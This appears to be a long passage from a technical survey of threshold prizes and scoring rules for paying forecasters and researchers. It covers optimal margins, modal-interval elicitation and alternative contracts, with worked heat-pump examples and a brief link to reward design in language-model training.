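The best margin depends on how good the forecaster is. With normal errors, a 1% improvement in precision raises the hit probability by at most 0.48 percentage points, which happens when the margin is one standard deviation. If the forecaster becomes three times as precise and the margin stays where it is, it equals three of the new, smaller standard deviations, and the forecaster wins 99.7% of the time. A further 1% improvement then adds only 0.027 points, about 5% of the maximum gain.

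Suppose that better tools cut the cost of precision in the example from 0.1 to 0.01. If the margin stays at 0.207, the agent raises its precision from 4.84 to 11.5. If the principal also narrowed the margin to 0.0207, precision would rise to 48.4, so keeping the margin fixed gives up most of the possible gain.

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) finds the same turning point in a model of learning. The learners in the paper choose between two options using a noisy internal signal. Gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors, gradually makes this signal more precise. Easier tasks have a larger true difference between the options. With normal noise, the learner improves fastest when that difference equals one standard deviation of the noise, and it then answers correctly about 84% of the time. This corresponds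 to a hit probability of 68% for a forecast, because a forecast can miss the margin in either direction, while a wrong answer requires a large error in one particular direction. The paper's optimal accuracies for Laplace and Cauchy noise, 82% and 75%, likewise correspond to the 63% and 50% in Wu's model.

Wilson and colleagues also calculated how precision grows with training time. If the trainer makes the task harder as the learner improves, so that the error rate stays constant, precision grows with the square root of training time. If the difficulty stays fixed and the noise is normal, precision grows far more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of training time. In one of their simulations, a small neural network learned to classify handwritten digits, and its accuracy on new images was highest when they held its training accuracy at about 85%.

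If gradient methods trained a forecaster directly on its hit probability, the forecaster would follow the same equation, with the margin in place of the task's difficulty, even if precision took no effort. But the equation assumes that training shrinks the noise without changing its shape, much as Wu assumes research does. It also does not apply to every learner. Wilson and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner with a perfect memory would learn equally well from the same examples in any order.

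Some developers already tighten rewards as training proceeds. *Q-DeepSight* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, uses a smooth reward of 2/(1 + exp(ke)), where e is the squared error. It increases k during training because otherwise the reward would barely respond to small errors. Narrowing the margin would similarly tighten a threshold prize.

The ideal hit rate in training may be lower than 68%. *Learning on the Job* (2025) argues that GRPO learns most from questions with a 50% success rate, and *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) notes that GRPO's training signal is weak when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. The two targets conflict little, because in the worked example the gain from a 1% improvement in precision at a 50% hit rate is 89% of the peak gain.

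### Higher costs and smaller budgets

Wu shows that when the cost of research rises, the principal should usually require less accuracy for the prize. If the extra cost rises with precision, the best margin is at least as wide as before and the precision it induces is no higher. In the worked example, doubling the cost to 0.2λ doubles the best margin to 0.413 and halves the precision to 2.42.

A smaller budget has the same effect, because the agent responds to the cost of research relative to the prize. A manufacturer that cuts the prize from $20,000 to $10,000 should therefore widen the margin from about 2,070 heat pumps to 4,130. With the old margin, the agent would do no research, because the first unit of precision would cost $2,000 and add only about $1,650 to the expected prize. Wu finds that, if the cost of precision is convex, the margin should also widen for a noisier subject, where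 the same research leaves a larger error.

When costs are proportional to precision, even a small budget will always induce some research if the margin is wide enough. This does not hold when effort is all or nothing, as in *Midterm Review* (2026), where an agent either works or does not, and receives a capped prize if its output meets a set standard. The agent can be induced to work only if the cap reaches a minimum, and a principal who also wants a profit may need a higher cap.

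Higher costs occasionally call for a narrower margin. Suppose a free industry summary that made rough estimates cheap disappears, while a full survey of distributors costs the same as before. Rough work is now less attractive relative to careful work, so the consultant may choose a higher precision under any given margin, and the principal can narrow the margin. But if the consultant was already just breaking even beyond the turning point, any cost increase that affects the margin must widen it.

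### Paying less for the same precision

Papers on paying for information differ in what they assume the principal wants. Liu and Saona point out that the principal maximises precision in Wu's main model but minimises payment in Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Buying Opinions*. Wu also treats a version of the second problem, in which the principal values precision but keeps whatever it does not pay out, and each payment is still capped. This principal can first work out the lowest expected payment for each level of precision and then decide which level to buy.

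Theorem 4 gives that lowest payment for costs that start at zero and are increasing, convex and smooth. To buy a precision of λ, the principal finds the smallest z that satisfies

2zφ(z) = λc′(λ)

and sets the margin to z/λ. The expected payment is then 2Φ(z) − 1. If the equation has no solution, no payment within the cap can buy that precision.

In the worked example, a precision of 4 requires 2zφ(z) = 0.4. The smaller solution, z = 0.60, gives a margin of 0.15 and an expected payment of about 0.45. The larger solution, z = 1.46, gives a margin of 0.366, which also leads the agent to choose a precision of 4 but raises the expected payment to 0.86. In the heat pump example, the manufacturer would pay about $9,000 on average with the narrow margin and $17,100 with the wide one, for the same quality of forecast. The best truncated quadratic needs an expected payment of 0.49 to reach a precision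 of 4, and the bell-shaped reward cannot reach it.

Raising precision from 4 to the maximum of 4.84 increases the expected payment by half, from 0.45 to 0.68. The marginal cost of precision is 0.1/(1 − z²) per unit, where z is the margin in standard deviations. This cost is 0.16 at a precision of 4 and 0.33 at 4.7, and it grows without limit as z approaches 1. As long as extra precision has a finite value, a principal who cares about savings will therefore stop short of the maximum and set the margin below one standard deviation. Such a principal should expect even a diligent agent to hit less than 68% of the time.

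This principal also needs a different condition on the errors. By Theorem 3, a threshold prize is the cheapest way to obtain every attainable precision, for all costs of the kind just described, if and only if the smaller of η(x) and 1 never decreases as x increases. The elasticity η(x) may therefore fall as long as it stays above 1, whereas Theorem 1 allowed it to fall only below 1. A distribution that meets both conditions has the monotone likelihood ratio property.

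The reversal occurs because a principal that values savings has to rank different errors from one that doesn't. A principal with no use for savings only has to rank errors with an elasticity above 1. One that values savings wants the most incentive per dollar, so it starts with the errors of lowest elasticity and stops before reaching 1. The mixture of normal errors whose elasticity dips from 0.75 to 0.67 therefore meets the condition of Theorem 1 but not that of Theorem 3. The exp(1/x) distribution, Wu's counterexample to Theorem 1, meets the condition of Theorem 3 once its corners are smooth. This depends on the cost starting at zero. With a large enough licence fee, the principal would again have to pay for errors beyond the turning point to get the agent to accept, and their order would matter.

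## What report the prize makes truthful

The margin affects what the agent reports as well as how hard it works. An agent that wants the prize reports the number most likely to land within the margin, which may not be the average of what it expects. In Wu's model the two coincide because the errors are symmetric with a single peak. For many real quantities they differ, sometimes so much that the principal learns almost nothing from the report most likely to win.

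### The likeliest interval

Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the agent's posterior. A report of a wins if the outcome lies between a − d and a + d, which has probability

F(a + d) − F(a − d)

The agent therefore reports the midpoint of the interval of width 2d that holds the most probability. Statisticians call this interval the modal interval. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, notes that this midpoint is, strictly speaking, the best report under a hit-or-miss score, although people sometimes describe it as a score for the mode, the most likely value.

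Moving the interval slightly to the right gains probability at its right end and loses probability at its left end. At the best report, the posterior density is therefore the same at both ends, unless the interval has reached the edge of the possible outcomes. If the posterior is symmetric with one peak, this happens when the interval is centred on the peak, which is also the mean and the median. Gneiting explains, using a 1969 result by Granger, that a wide range of symmetric scores then lead to the same report. Squared error, absolute error and the threshold prize all elicit this common centre, so the principal has no reason to prefer one of them on grounds of honesty.

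### Three beliefs without a single centre

Suppose the heat pump manufacturer asks how long a new compressor will run before its first fault. The agent's posterior is exponential with a mean of μ years, so the density is highest at zero and falls from there. The most likely interval of length 2d therefore runs from 0 to 2d, so the best report is d, whatever the value of μ.

With a margin of one year, an agent that expects the compressor to last eight years on average reports one year, which wins 22% of the time, whereas reporting eight would win only 9%. An agent that expects sixteen years also reports one, so the manufacturer learns nothing about the average from the report. It also gets no research, because tests that reveal the average μ but leave the posterior exponential do not change the agent's report and so do not raise its average chance of winning.

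Now suppose the manufacturer asks how many extra pumps it will sell because of a proposed subsidy. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the subsidy fails and extra sales are near zero, and a 40% chance that it passes and they are near 10,000. The mean is 4,000. If sales in each case are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the margin is 1,000, a report near zero wins about 41% of the time, one near 10,000 wins about 27% of the time, and a report of 4,000 almost never wins.

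The agent therefore reports a number near zero. If the chance of the subsidy passing rises from 49% to 51%, the mean rises by 200 pumps, but the best report jumps by 10,000. If the margin is instead 6,000, a single interval covers most of both clusters, and the best report at the original 49% chance moves to about 4,800, an outcome the agent considers almost impossible.

The third case is a yes-or-no event, scored as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. With a margin below one half, no report can win under both outcomes. An agent does best by reporting 1, or any number within the margin of 1, whether it thinks the event has a 51% chance or a 99% chance. With a margin of 0.1, an agent that honestly reported a belief of 0.7 would never win. If the margin is one half or more, a report of 0.5 always wins. With a smaller margin, the prize can still reward research into yes-or-no events, as the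 hit-or-miss rule in the first section did, but the report shows only which answer the agent thinks is more likely.

Economists use threshold prizes to elicit beliefs in experiments, and the gap between the mode and the mean of a participant's belief can change the conclusions. *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (Canen and Chakraborty, 2022) re-examines Cantoni and colleagues' study of protests in Hong Kong. The study paid participants 10 Hong Kong dollars for guessing, to within two percentage points, what share of the other participants planned to attend. Canen and Chakraborty show that if a belief has a single peak, the best guess lies within the margin of the mode. In their example, a participant's belief has a mode of 14% and a mean of 27%. When the participant learns that the true share is 17%, the mode rises and the mean falls.

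Cantoni and colleagues found that people who raised their estimate of turnout became less likely to protest, and took this as evidence against theories in which protesters encourage one another. Canen and Chakraborty fitted belief distributions to the data and found that, for over a third of the participants, the mean of their beliefs would have moved in the opposite direction to the reported guess. The data are therefore also compatible with the theories that the original study rejected.

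### Confidence and large misses

Suppose two consultants both forecast sales of 50,000 heat pumps, one with a standard deviation of 2,000 and the other with 4,000. Under a threshold prize, both submit 50,000, so the manufacturer cannot tell which forecast deserves more trust.

Asking agents to state their precision as well does not help. Wu calls this cheap talk, because an agent would state whichever precision led to the largest expected payment. If the payment ignores the statement, every statement is equally good for the agent. If stating a low precision earned a wider margin for the same prize, every agent would claim low precision. In Wu's model, the principal loses nothing by not asking, since it knows the cost function and can work out which precision the agent will choose. It does lose something when questions vary in difficulty and only the agent learns how hard each one was.

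The prize also treats a narrow miss and a huge one alike. Suppose the agent sees a 90% chance of sales near 50,000 and a 10% chance that a competitor's launch will reduce them. Its best report is near 50,000 whether the launch would cut sales to 40,000 or to 5,000, although mean sales are about 49,000 in the first case and 45,500 in the second.

This indifference to the size of a miss also affects how the agent does its research. It prefers a method that wins the prize 61% of the time and otherwise misses by 30,000 pumps to one that wins 60% of the time and otherwise misses by 3,000. A manufacturer that has to store unsold pumps would much rather have the second method. But a fixed prize also prevents one freak outcome from dominating the agent's reward, which can happen under squared error.

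### Which summaries a score can elicit

These cases belong to a general theory of point forecasts, which are single numbers. In Gneiting's terms, a score is consistent for a summary of a belief, such as the mean, if reporting that summary always gives the best expected score. The summary is elicitable if some score makes it the only best report. The mean and the median are elicitable.

Gneiting simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price to show what happens when an evaluator ignores this. A statistician knew how the prices arose and always forecast the true mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error. The pessimist did slightly better on absolute error, averaging 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The optimist won on error relative to the forecast, averaging 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97. Gneiting concludes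 that anyone requesting a forecast should either disclose the score in advance or name the summary they want.

Some summaries are not elicitable by any score. Osband found a simple test in 1985. If the same report is best under two different beliefs, it must also be best for an agent unsure which of them is right, because that agent's expected score is an average of the expected scores under the two beliefs. Variance fails this test. An agent certain of 0 and an agent certain of 10 both have a variance of zero, but an agent that gives each value an even chance has a variance of 25.

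For the same reason, no score can elicit the hit probability from a report of that number alone, even though it equals the agent's expected earnings from a prize of 1. With a margin of 1, each of the two certain agents has a hit probability of 100%, while the undecided one has 50%. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) makes the equivalent point about the probability of the most likely outcome when there are finitely many outcomes.

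The mode passes Osband's test, but it isn't elicitable either. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved this even for beliefs with a continuous density and a single peak. Their proof starts from a nearly flat density on an interval, where a tiny bump can put the peak at either of two points while barely changing the expected score of any report. A valid score would have to favour whichever point is the mode, so in the limit both points must have the same expected score. A principal therefore cannot elicit the exact mode by shrinking the margin to zero, because the chance of winning also falls to zero.

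With a positive margin, the midpoint of the modal interval is elicitable, and the hit-or-miss score is essentially the only one that elicits it. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved this in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* for any class of beliefs that includes every density on a bounded range. The only other scores that work rescale this one or add a payment that depends on the outcome alone. This is unusual, since most summaries that statisticians have studied are either not elicitable or have many suitable scores. Because the score is essentially unique, the shaped rewards in the previous section, which give partial credit for near misses, elicit something else when beliefs are lopsided. Replacing a threshold prize with one of them can therefore change the honest answer as well as the amount of research.

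Even an elicitable midpoint can be hard to find from data. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, used a distribution with a broad peak at 2, which holds three quarters of the probability, and a narrow, very slightly higher peak near −2. With a margin of 0.1, the correct midpoint is near −2. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 10,000 outcomes and chose the midpoint that would have scored the most hits. The chosen midpoint was closer to the correct peak than to the other in only 447 trials. A forecaster that learns from past outcomes would have the same difficulty whenever two intervals are almost equally likely.

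The margin also determines which peak is best to report. At a margin of 0.5, the interval around 2 holds about 20% of the probability and the one around −2 about 18%, so the best report moves to the broad peak at 2. A principal who adjusts the margin to get more research may also change the honest answer.

### Asking for an interval or a distribution

One remedy is to ask for two numbers. In an 80% equal-tailed interval, the agent gives the outcome a 10% chance of falling below the lower end and a 10% chance of falling above the upper end. The Winkler interval score elicits this interval. For an interval from l to u, it is

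(u − l) + 10 × (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

where lower is better. The agent pays for width, but each unit by which the outcome falls outside costs as much as ten units of width.

For the compressor, an agent whose belief has a mean of eight years would report an interval from about 0.8 to 18.4 years, and one whose belief has a mean of sixteen would report an interval twice as long. The manufacturer could then tell the two beliefs apart. In the subsidy example, the interval would run from about −1,000 to 10,700 pumps. That interval would show that the agent is very uncertain, but not that it considers the middle of the range almost impossible.

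The score's penalty grows without limit as the outcome moves away from the interval, which is a problem for a principal with a fixed budget because limited liability sets a minimum on the agent's pay. Capping the penalty may change the agent's best interval, since all outcomes beyond the cap then carry the same penalty. Asking instead for the shortest interval with an 80% chance of containing the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score elicits that interval for broad classes of beliefs.

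A full probability distribution would show both clusters, and Brehmer and Gneiting call such forecasts the gold standard. Summaries cannot always replace one, since Dearborn and Frongillo proved that no finite list of the usual kinds of summary, such as means and quantiles, determines the modal midpoint for every belief. But a distribution takes more work to report and score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) consider it generally impractical to make a language model list and score every possible answer when there are very many.

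The principal could also ask for a distribution, find its modal interval, and pay the threshold prize if the outcome falls inside. Gneiting proves that applying a consistent score in this way gives a proper scoring rule, so an honest distribution is among the agent's best reports. The incentive to research is the same as before, but the agent gains nothing by getting any feature of the distribution right other than the modal interval. A rule that rewards the whole distribution would fix this, but it may reward research only weakly, as the quadratic rule did in the first section.

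### Measuring the error as a ratio

For a positive, skewed quantity such as a lifetime or a delay, the principal can define the margin as a ratio, which makes the prize a threshold prize on the logarithm of the outcome. Gneiting describes a proposal for predicting survival that counts a forecast as accurate if the outcome lies between half and twice the predicted time. A prediction of two months would be accurate if the patient died between one and four months later.

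The change solves the compressor problem. If the agent wins when the outcome lies between x/k and kx, its chance of winning with an exponential posterior is

exp(−x/(kμ)) − exp(−kx/μ)

The best report is x = 2μ ln k/(k − 1/k). For k = 2 this is 0.92μ, so an agent with a mean of eight years reports 7.4 and one with a mean of sixteen reports 14.8. Each wins about 47% of the time. Now learning μ changes the agent's report and raises its average chance of winning, so it has a reason to test the compressor.

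If the logarithm of the outcome has a normal posterior, the agent reports the median. A manufacturer that needs the mean must adjust the answer, and the adjustment depends on the posterior's spread, which the agent has not reported. When the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 65% larger than the median. The principal also has to know in advance which scale makes the agent's belief roughly symmetric. Logarithms are undefined for outcomes of zero or below, so they don't work for the subsidy example. A custom scale could merge the two clusters in that example into one peak, but the principal would need to know a lot about the agent's belief to design it.

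### Paying for stated confidence

The principal can also keep the single-number forecast and ask for the probability that it will hit. Damani and colleagues designed a reward of this type for training language models to answer questions with a stated confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same formula. Let h be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

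h − (q − h)²

The squared term is a Brier score, so for any given answer the agent does best by stating the true probability p that it is correct. The expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. If a hit within the margin counts as a correct answer, the agent still reports the midpoint of the modal interval, and the principal also learns the hit probability. No score could elicit that probability without the forecast it refers to, but here the agent reports both.

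Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic score can encourage wrong answers. An agent that gives an absurd forecast with zero confidence loses nothing under that score, and it scores higher this way than with its best forecast if that forecast has less than about a 65% chance of hitting. The Brier score causes the same problem if it has too much weight. If it counts twice as much as the hit, an absurd forecast scores higher whenever the agent's best forecast has less than a 50% chance of hitting.

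In a contract, limited liability raises the price of this repair. The reward can be as low as −1, so the principal has to shift and rescale it to fit between zero and the budget. If the Brier term has weight w, the payment becomes

[h + w − w(q − h)²]/(1 + w)

An agent that does no research and admits that its forecast is worthless now receives w/(1 + w) for certain. With equal weights, this is half the budget.

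The next table applies this payment to the worked example from the previous section, with a prize of $20,000. Each row uses the margin that yields the most precision for its weight. The last column gives the expected loss from overstating confidence by 20 percentage points.

| Weight on confidence | Precision | Standard deviation of error, in heat pumps | Loss from overstating |
|---|---|---|---|
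| 0 | 4.84 | 2,070 | $0 |
| 0.1 | 4.57 | 2,190 | $73 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 2,850 | $400 |

A small weight on confidence reduces precision by only 6%. In theory, that weight is enough to make the agent report its confidence honestly, since it loses something by stating any other number. But if working out its hit probability takes effort, the agent may not bother for $73. Equal weights give it a stronger reason to do so, but they reduce precision by more than a quarter.

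## How the best payment changes with the kind of effort and report

Wu's result applies to research that makes a numerical estimate more precise, funded by a principal who gains nothing from spending less. Other economists and computer scientists have worked out the best payment under different assumptions. Many of their rules still pay nothing for a wrong answer, but the reward for a right one usually depends on which answer it is.

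### Research that the agent either does or skips

In Li and colleagues' model, the agent decides only whether to do a given piece of research. The principal and the agent both know the prior, and every payment must lie between zero and the budget. The principal wants the payment rule under which doing the research most increases the agent's expected payment, because the agent will then do the research even when it takes a lot of effort.

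Suppose the heat pump manufacturer wants to know whether a competitor will launch a rival pump next year. Everyone initially puts the probability of a launch at 20%. The consultant can call suppliers, which will either rule out the launch or raise its probability to 40%. These two outcomes are equally likely. With a budget of $20,000, the best rule pays $20,000 for correctly predicting a launch, $5,000 for correctly predicting no launch, and nothing for a wrong answer.

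A consultant who makes no calls expects $4,000 from either answer. One who makes the calls predicts a launch half the time, with an expected payment of $8,000, and otherwise predicts no launch and is certain to receive $5,000. That averages $6,500, so the calls add $2,500. If either correct answer paid $20,000, the calls would add nothing, because the consultant would predict no launch whatever the suppliers said. Under a quadratic payment with the same maximum, the calls would add $800.

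The result can be seen on a graph of the agent's expected payment against its belief. Each possible report gives a straight line, and the honest report is always on the highest line at the agent's belief, so the graph curves upwards. The value of research is the average height at the beliefs it can lead to, minus the height at the prior. Two straight lines that meet at the prior form a V. Any other upward-curving graph with the same height at the prior and at both ends lies on or below the V, so it gives no more reward for research than the V does.

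At the tip of the V, an uninformed agent is indifferent between the two answers, so the less likely answer must pay more. The principal needs to know only the prior to set the two amounts. If the prior is 50%, the amounts are equal, and the rule is the hit-or-miss prize from the first section.

The V also applies to a quantity with a known range, if the principal requires a rule that elicits the mean. For a market share with a prior mean of 50%, one optimal rule pays the budget times the actual share if the report is above 50%, and the budget times the remaining share if it is below. Li and colleagues note that requiring the mean can weaken the incentive. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and research would reveal which. Under the proportional rule, doing the research raises the expected payment by 10% of the budget. Under a threshold prize with a margin of five points,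 it raises the expected payment by 50% of the budget.

When the principal asks several questions, averaging the scores can lose most of the incentive the budget could provide. For example, research might have a one in ten chance of settling each of ten yes-or-no questions with even odds. If the principal averages hit-or-miss scores, doing the research raises the agent's expected payment by 5% of the budget. If the agent can instead choose, after the research, which one answer counts, the increase is about 33%. Li and colleagues prove that letting the agent choose is optimal when the possible beliefs are symmetric around the prior, and that some rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive.

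### Many small pieces of evidence

The V rule works badly when evidence comes in small pieces. Once the agent's belief has moved well away from the prior, one more piece won't change its answer and so earns it nothing.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) studied a forecaster who predicts whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads. The forecaster can pay for practice flips one at a time and stop at any point. Liu and Saona describe the principal in this paper as wanting the most precise forecast. According to Li and colleagues, the paper characterises the best payment rules in the limit as the cost per flip approaches zero.

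The value of one more flip has a simple approximation. Let H(x) be the expected payment of an honest forecaster with belief x, and suppose that belief rests on the equivalent of n flips. The next flip shifts the belief by an amount with mean zero and variance x(1 − x)/(n + 1)². It therefore raises the expected payment by about

½H″(x) · x(1 − x)/(n + 1)²

H″ is zero on the straight arms of a V, so the forecaster stops flipping there. A principal who wants precision at every belief therefore needs a payment whose graph curves everywhere.

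The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its curvature is proportional to 1/[x(1 − x)], which cancels the x(1 − x) in the formula, so the next flip is worth the same at every belief. The quadratic rule has constant curvature, so a flip is worth about five times as much at a belief of 50% as at 5%. If both rules are scaled to span the same range of expected payments, the logarithmic rule rewards a flip 28% less than the quadratic at 50% and almost four times as much at 5%.

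Chen and Yu proved that the logarithmic rule is the best smooth rule for this kind of sampling, if the principal judges each rule by the situation in which it rewards a flip least. But they cap only the expected payment of an honest forecaster, whereas Wu caps every payment. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who calls an event nearly impossible can lose an almost unlimited amount if the event happens, so a principal who cannot fine the agent cannot use the rule.

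### A principal who does not know what the agent can learn

The same paper considers a principal who knows only a list of the kinds of research the agent might be able to do, and who wants to make the smallest reward for any of them as large as possible. With one kind on the list and a yes-or-no question, the best graph is again a V. With finitely many kinds, it consists of several straight pieces, and Chen and Yu give an efficient method for computing it.

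The quadratic rule becomes optimal when the agent might make a small refinement of a given variance at any belief. The worst case is the belief where the graph is least curved, so the principal wants the curvature there to be as large as possible. On a yes-or-no question, a graph with curvature of at least k everywhere must dip at least k/8 below the average of its two ends. If expected payments lie between 0 and 1, k can be at most 8. The quadratic graph (2x − 1)² reaches this limit because its curvature is 8 everywhere.

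Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when every payment is capped. Suppose a rule designed for the true prior would make research worth a fraction c of the budget. A principal who doesn't know the prior can use the quadratic rule to guarantee at least c² of the budget, and no single rule can guarantee more than 32c². If c is 1%, these bounds are 0.01% and 0.32% of the budget. Knowing the prior can therefore matter far more than choosing well among rules that don't depend on it.

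In Carroll's (2019) model, as Whitmeyer and Zhang describe it, the principal has limited knowledge of how the agent can learn and ranks contracts by the result each one guarantees in the worst case.

### A search that may find nothing

*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies an agent who looks for a particular piece of evidence, such as a red flag in a company's accounts. Each period of searching takes effort and may turn up the evidence. Finding nothing is also informative, so the agent's belief changes gradually as the search goes on. The principal caps the reward and wants the agent to keep searching for as long as possible.

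Suppose the manufacturer is considering buying a supplier and thinks there is an 80% chance that the supplier is hiding a large debt. An analyst can search the records at a cost of $1,000 a week. If the debt exists, each week of searching has a 30% chance of proving it. Each fruitless week lowers the probability of a debt, to 74% after the first, then 66%, 58% and 49%. The manufacturer pays $20,000 if the analyst correctly reports no debt, and must decide how much to pay for correctly reporting a debt.

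| Reward for correctly reporting a debt | Longest search the analyst will make |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2 weeks |
| $6,000 | 4 weeks |
| $8,000 | None |
| $20,000 | None |

A reward of $5,000 puts the tip of the V at the prior of 80%, which would be best for a single piece of research. Raising it to $6,000 gives the analyst more reason to continue in the later weeks, when the debt seems less likely. But at $8,000, the analyst can expect $6,400 from reporting a debt on the first day without searching, more than any search would bring after costs. The manufacturer should therefore set the reward at the highest level at which the analyst is still willing to start searching. Li and Libgober prove that a rule of this form is optimal whenever the evidence settles the question.

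If the evidence can point in only one direction and doesn't settle the question, a single rule announced at the start is still enough, but it may have to pay something for a wrong answer. An agent who finds a suggestive document has an intermediate belief. An option that pays a moderate amount whichever answer turns out to be right makes that belief more valuable, which gives the agent more reason to start searching. This option doesn't have to weaken the incentive at the end of the search, when the agent's belief is more extreme.

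The principal may need rewards that change over time when the evidence is inconclusive and can point either way. The rewards for an agent who has found nothing should then fall, because if they rose, the agent could idle and claim the larger reward later. In a ten-period example, Li and Libgober find that such rewards can sustain the whole search when each period costs up to 4.9% of the maximum reward, compared with 4.1% for a rule that takes one report at the end.

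### Free choice of what to learn

Wu's agent can only sharpen a signal of a given form. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang let the agent choose any research whose possible conclusions average out to the prior, with more effort needed for conclusions further from the prior. An agent could, for example, look only for evidence strong enough to justify a confident "yes", and otherwise accept a tentative "no". The principal decides which conclusions it wants and looks for the cheapest contract that produces them. It can pay the agent any amount but cannot fine it.

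They prove that the conclusions the principal wants the agent to reach determine how much more the principal must pay for one report than for another under each outcome. The principal can choose only the overall level of payments for each outcome. If the agent's alternatives to the contract are poor enough, the cheapest choice is to set the lowest payment for each outcome to zero.

A variant of their two-outcome example shows how the payments depend on the target. The prior probability of high demand is 60%, and reaching a belief x that demand is high costs the agent 2(x − 0.6)². If the principal pays 1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the agent chooses research that leaves it believing high demand is either 25% or 75% likely. Paying the same prize for either correct answer is therefore the cheapest way to produce those beliefs.

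Now suppose the principal wants a forecast of high demand to be more certain, so that the agent ends up putting the probability of high demand at either 25% or 85%. The cheapest contract then pays 1.08 for a correct "high" and 1.32 for a correct "low". Paying more for "low" improves the evidence for "high" because the agent gives up a larger possible payment by saying "high", so it looks for stronger evidence first.

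With three or more outcomes, only the lowest payment for each outcome has to be zero. Several reports may then earn something for the same outcome, which amounts to partial credit. The principal uses partial credit to influence what the agent learns. Wu's agent has only one thing to learn, so partial credit just weakens its incentive.

### A choice among distinct answers

Many questions have a short list of possible answers, such as which of three companies will win a contract. Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, assume that research on such a question either finds the truth or finds nothing, and that more effort makes finding the truth more likely. The principal wants to maximize the value of the report minus the payment. If the principal eventually learns the truth, some optimal contract pays only when the report is correct.

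Partial credit doesn't help here. An agent whose research succeeded knows the answer and can collect the full reward, so a payment for a wrong answer can go only to an agent whose research failed or who lied.

The reward can still vary from one answer to another, and Shao and Fang compute the best amounts by solving a series of linear programs. Suppose the three companies have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that research costs $3,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. The cheapest contract that makes research worthwhile pays $5,000 for correctly naming the first company, about $8,300 for the second and $12,500 for the third. An uninformed guess is then worth $2,500 whichever company the agent names, and the manufacturer pays $5,500 on average. If the prize were the same for every company, an agent that did no research could name the favourite and win half the time, so the prize would have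 to be $10,000 and would cost the manufacturer $8,000 on average.

Unequal rewards are better only if the principal wants to save money. If the principal has a hard budget and no use for savings, paying the full budget for any correct answer is optimal in this model. An uninformed agent can earn only the payment on the answer it would guess, while research lets it earn the payments on the other answers too, so raising any payment never reduces the incentive to do research. The equal prize failed in the rival-launch example because calling suppliers could raise the probability of a launch to at most 40%, which was too low to change the consultant's answer.

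Shao and Fang also consider a principal who never learns the truth and observes only a noisy result of acting on the report, such as the value of an investment portfolio. They assume that an honest report is worth at least a known amount more to the principal than a false one, and design a contract that is nearly as good as the best contract that induces honesty. They also prove that if honest reports are clearly more valuable than false ones, the principal can obtain them without giving up any profit.

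### A principal who wants profit

*Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025) studies investment firms in which a junior employee examines a company and recommends investing or passing. The employee chooses how accurate to be, and each further gain in accuracy takes more effort than the last. The firm later observes the company's return even if it passed, perhaps because a competitor invested. The firm wants the highest return after paying the employee. It cannot fine the employee, but it can pay a bonus of any size.

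In general, the firm needs at most three payment levels, one of them zero. The payments have to make extra accuracy worthwhile, and to stop the employee from skipping the research and always recommending "invest" or always recommending "pass". Because these three requirements are linear, the firm's cost-minimisation problem has a solution in which only a few quantities are positive, and the proof shows that no more than two of these are bonuses. The firm pays each bonus for one particular combination of recommendation and return.

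A single bonus is enough if good and bad companies are equally common, the distributions of their returns are mirror images, and a higher return is always at least as strong a sign of a good company as a lower one. The firm pays the bonus if the report is "invest" and the return is high enough, or if the report is "pass" and the return is low enough.

In the paper's numerical example, a good company returns 2 with a probability of 60%, and 0 or 1 with a probability of 20% each. A bad company returns 0 with a probability of 60%, and 1 or 2 with a probability of 20% each. A safe investment returns 1. The employee earns a bonus of 1/6 for saying "invest" if the company then returns 2, or for saying "pass" if it then returns 0. A return of 1 earns no bonus because it is equally likely for good and bad companies. This bonus leads the employee to choose perfect accuracy and leaves the firm with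 1.1 on average. Paying the employee the best fixed share of returns instead leads to an accuracy of 75% and leaves the firm with 1.008.

This threshold differs from Wu's because the firm rewards an extreme result in the recommended direction, while Wu's principal rewards closeness to a number. The firm has no cap on payments, so it can concentrate them on the returns that give the strongest evidence about the company. If those are not the most extreme returns, the best payment no longer follows a threshold. Keppo and Li give an example in which a return of 1.5 is three times as likely from a good company as from a bad one, while a return of 2 is equally likely from both. The firm should then reward an "invest" recommendation when the return is 1.5 but not when it is 2.

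### An agent who dislikes risk

Wu's theorem holds for any attitude to risk partly because Wu measures the cost of research in utility. Liu and Saona measure it in money, so the best rule depends on the agent's attitude to risk. They use the set-up of Li and colleagues, with one piece of research and a cap on every payment, but give the agent a known risk aversion ρ. For a yes-or-no question, the best rule still has one pair of payments for every report below the prior and another for every report above it, but the amounts depend on ρ as well as on the prior.

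They obtain the new amounts from a particular rule that is optimal for a risk-neutral agent. If that rule pays s, as a fraction of the budget, the risk-averse agent should receive

−(1/ρ) ln[1 − s + s·exp(−ρ)]

This is the certain payment that the agent values as much as a lottery with a probability s of winning the whole budget.

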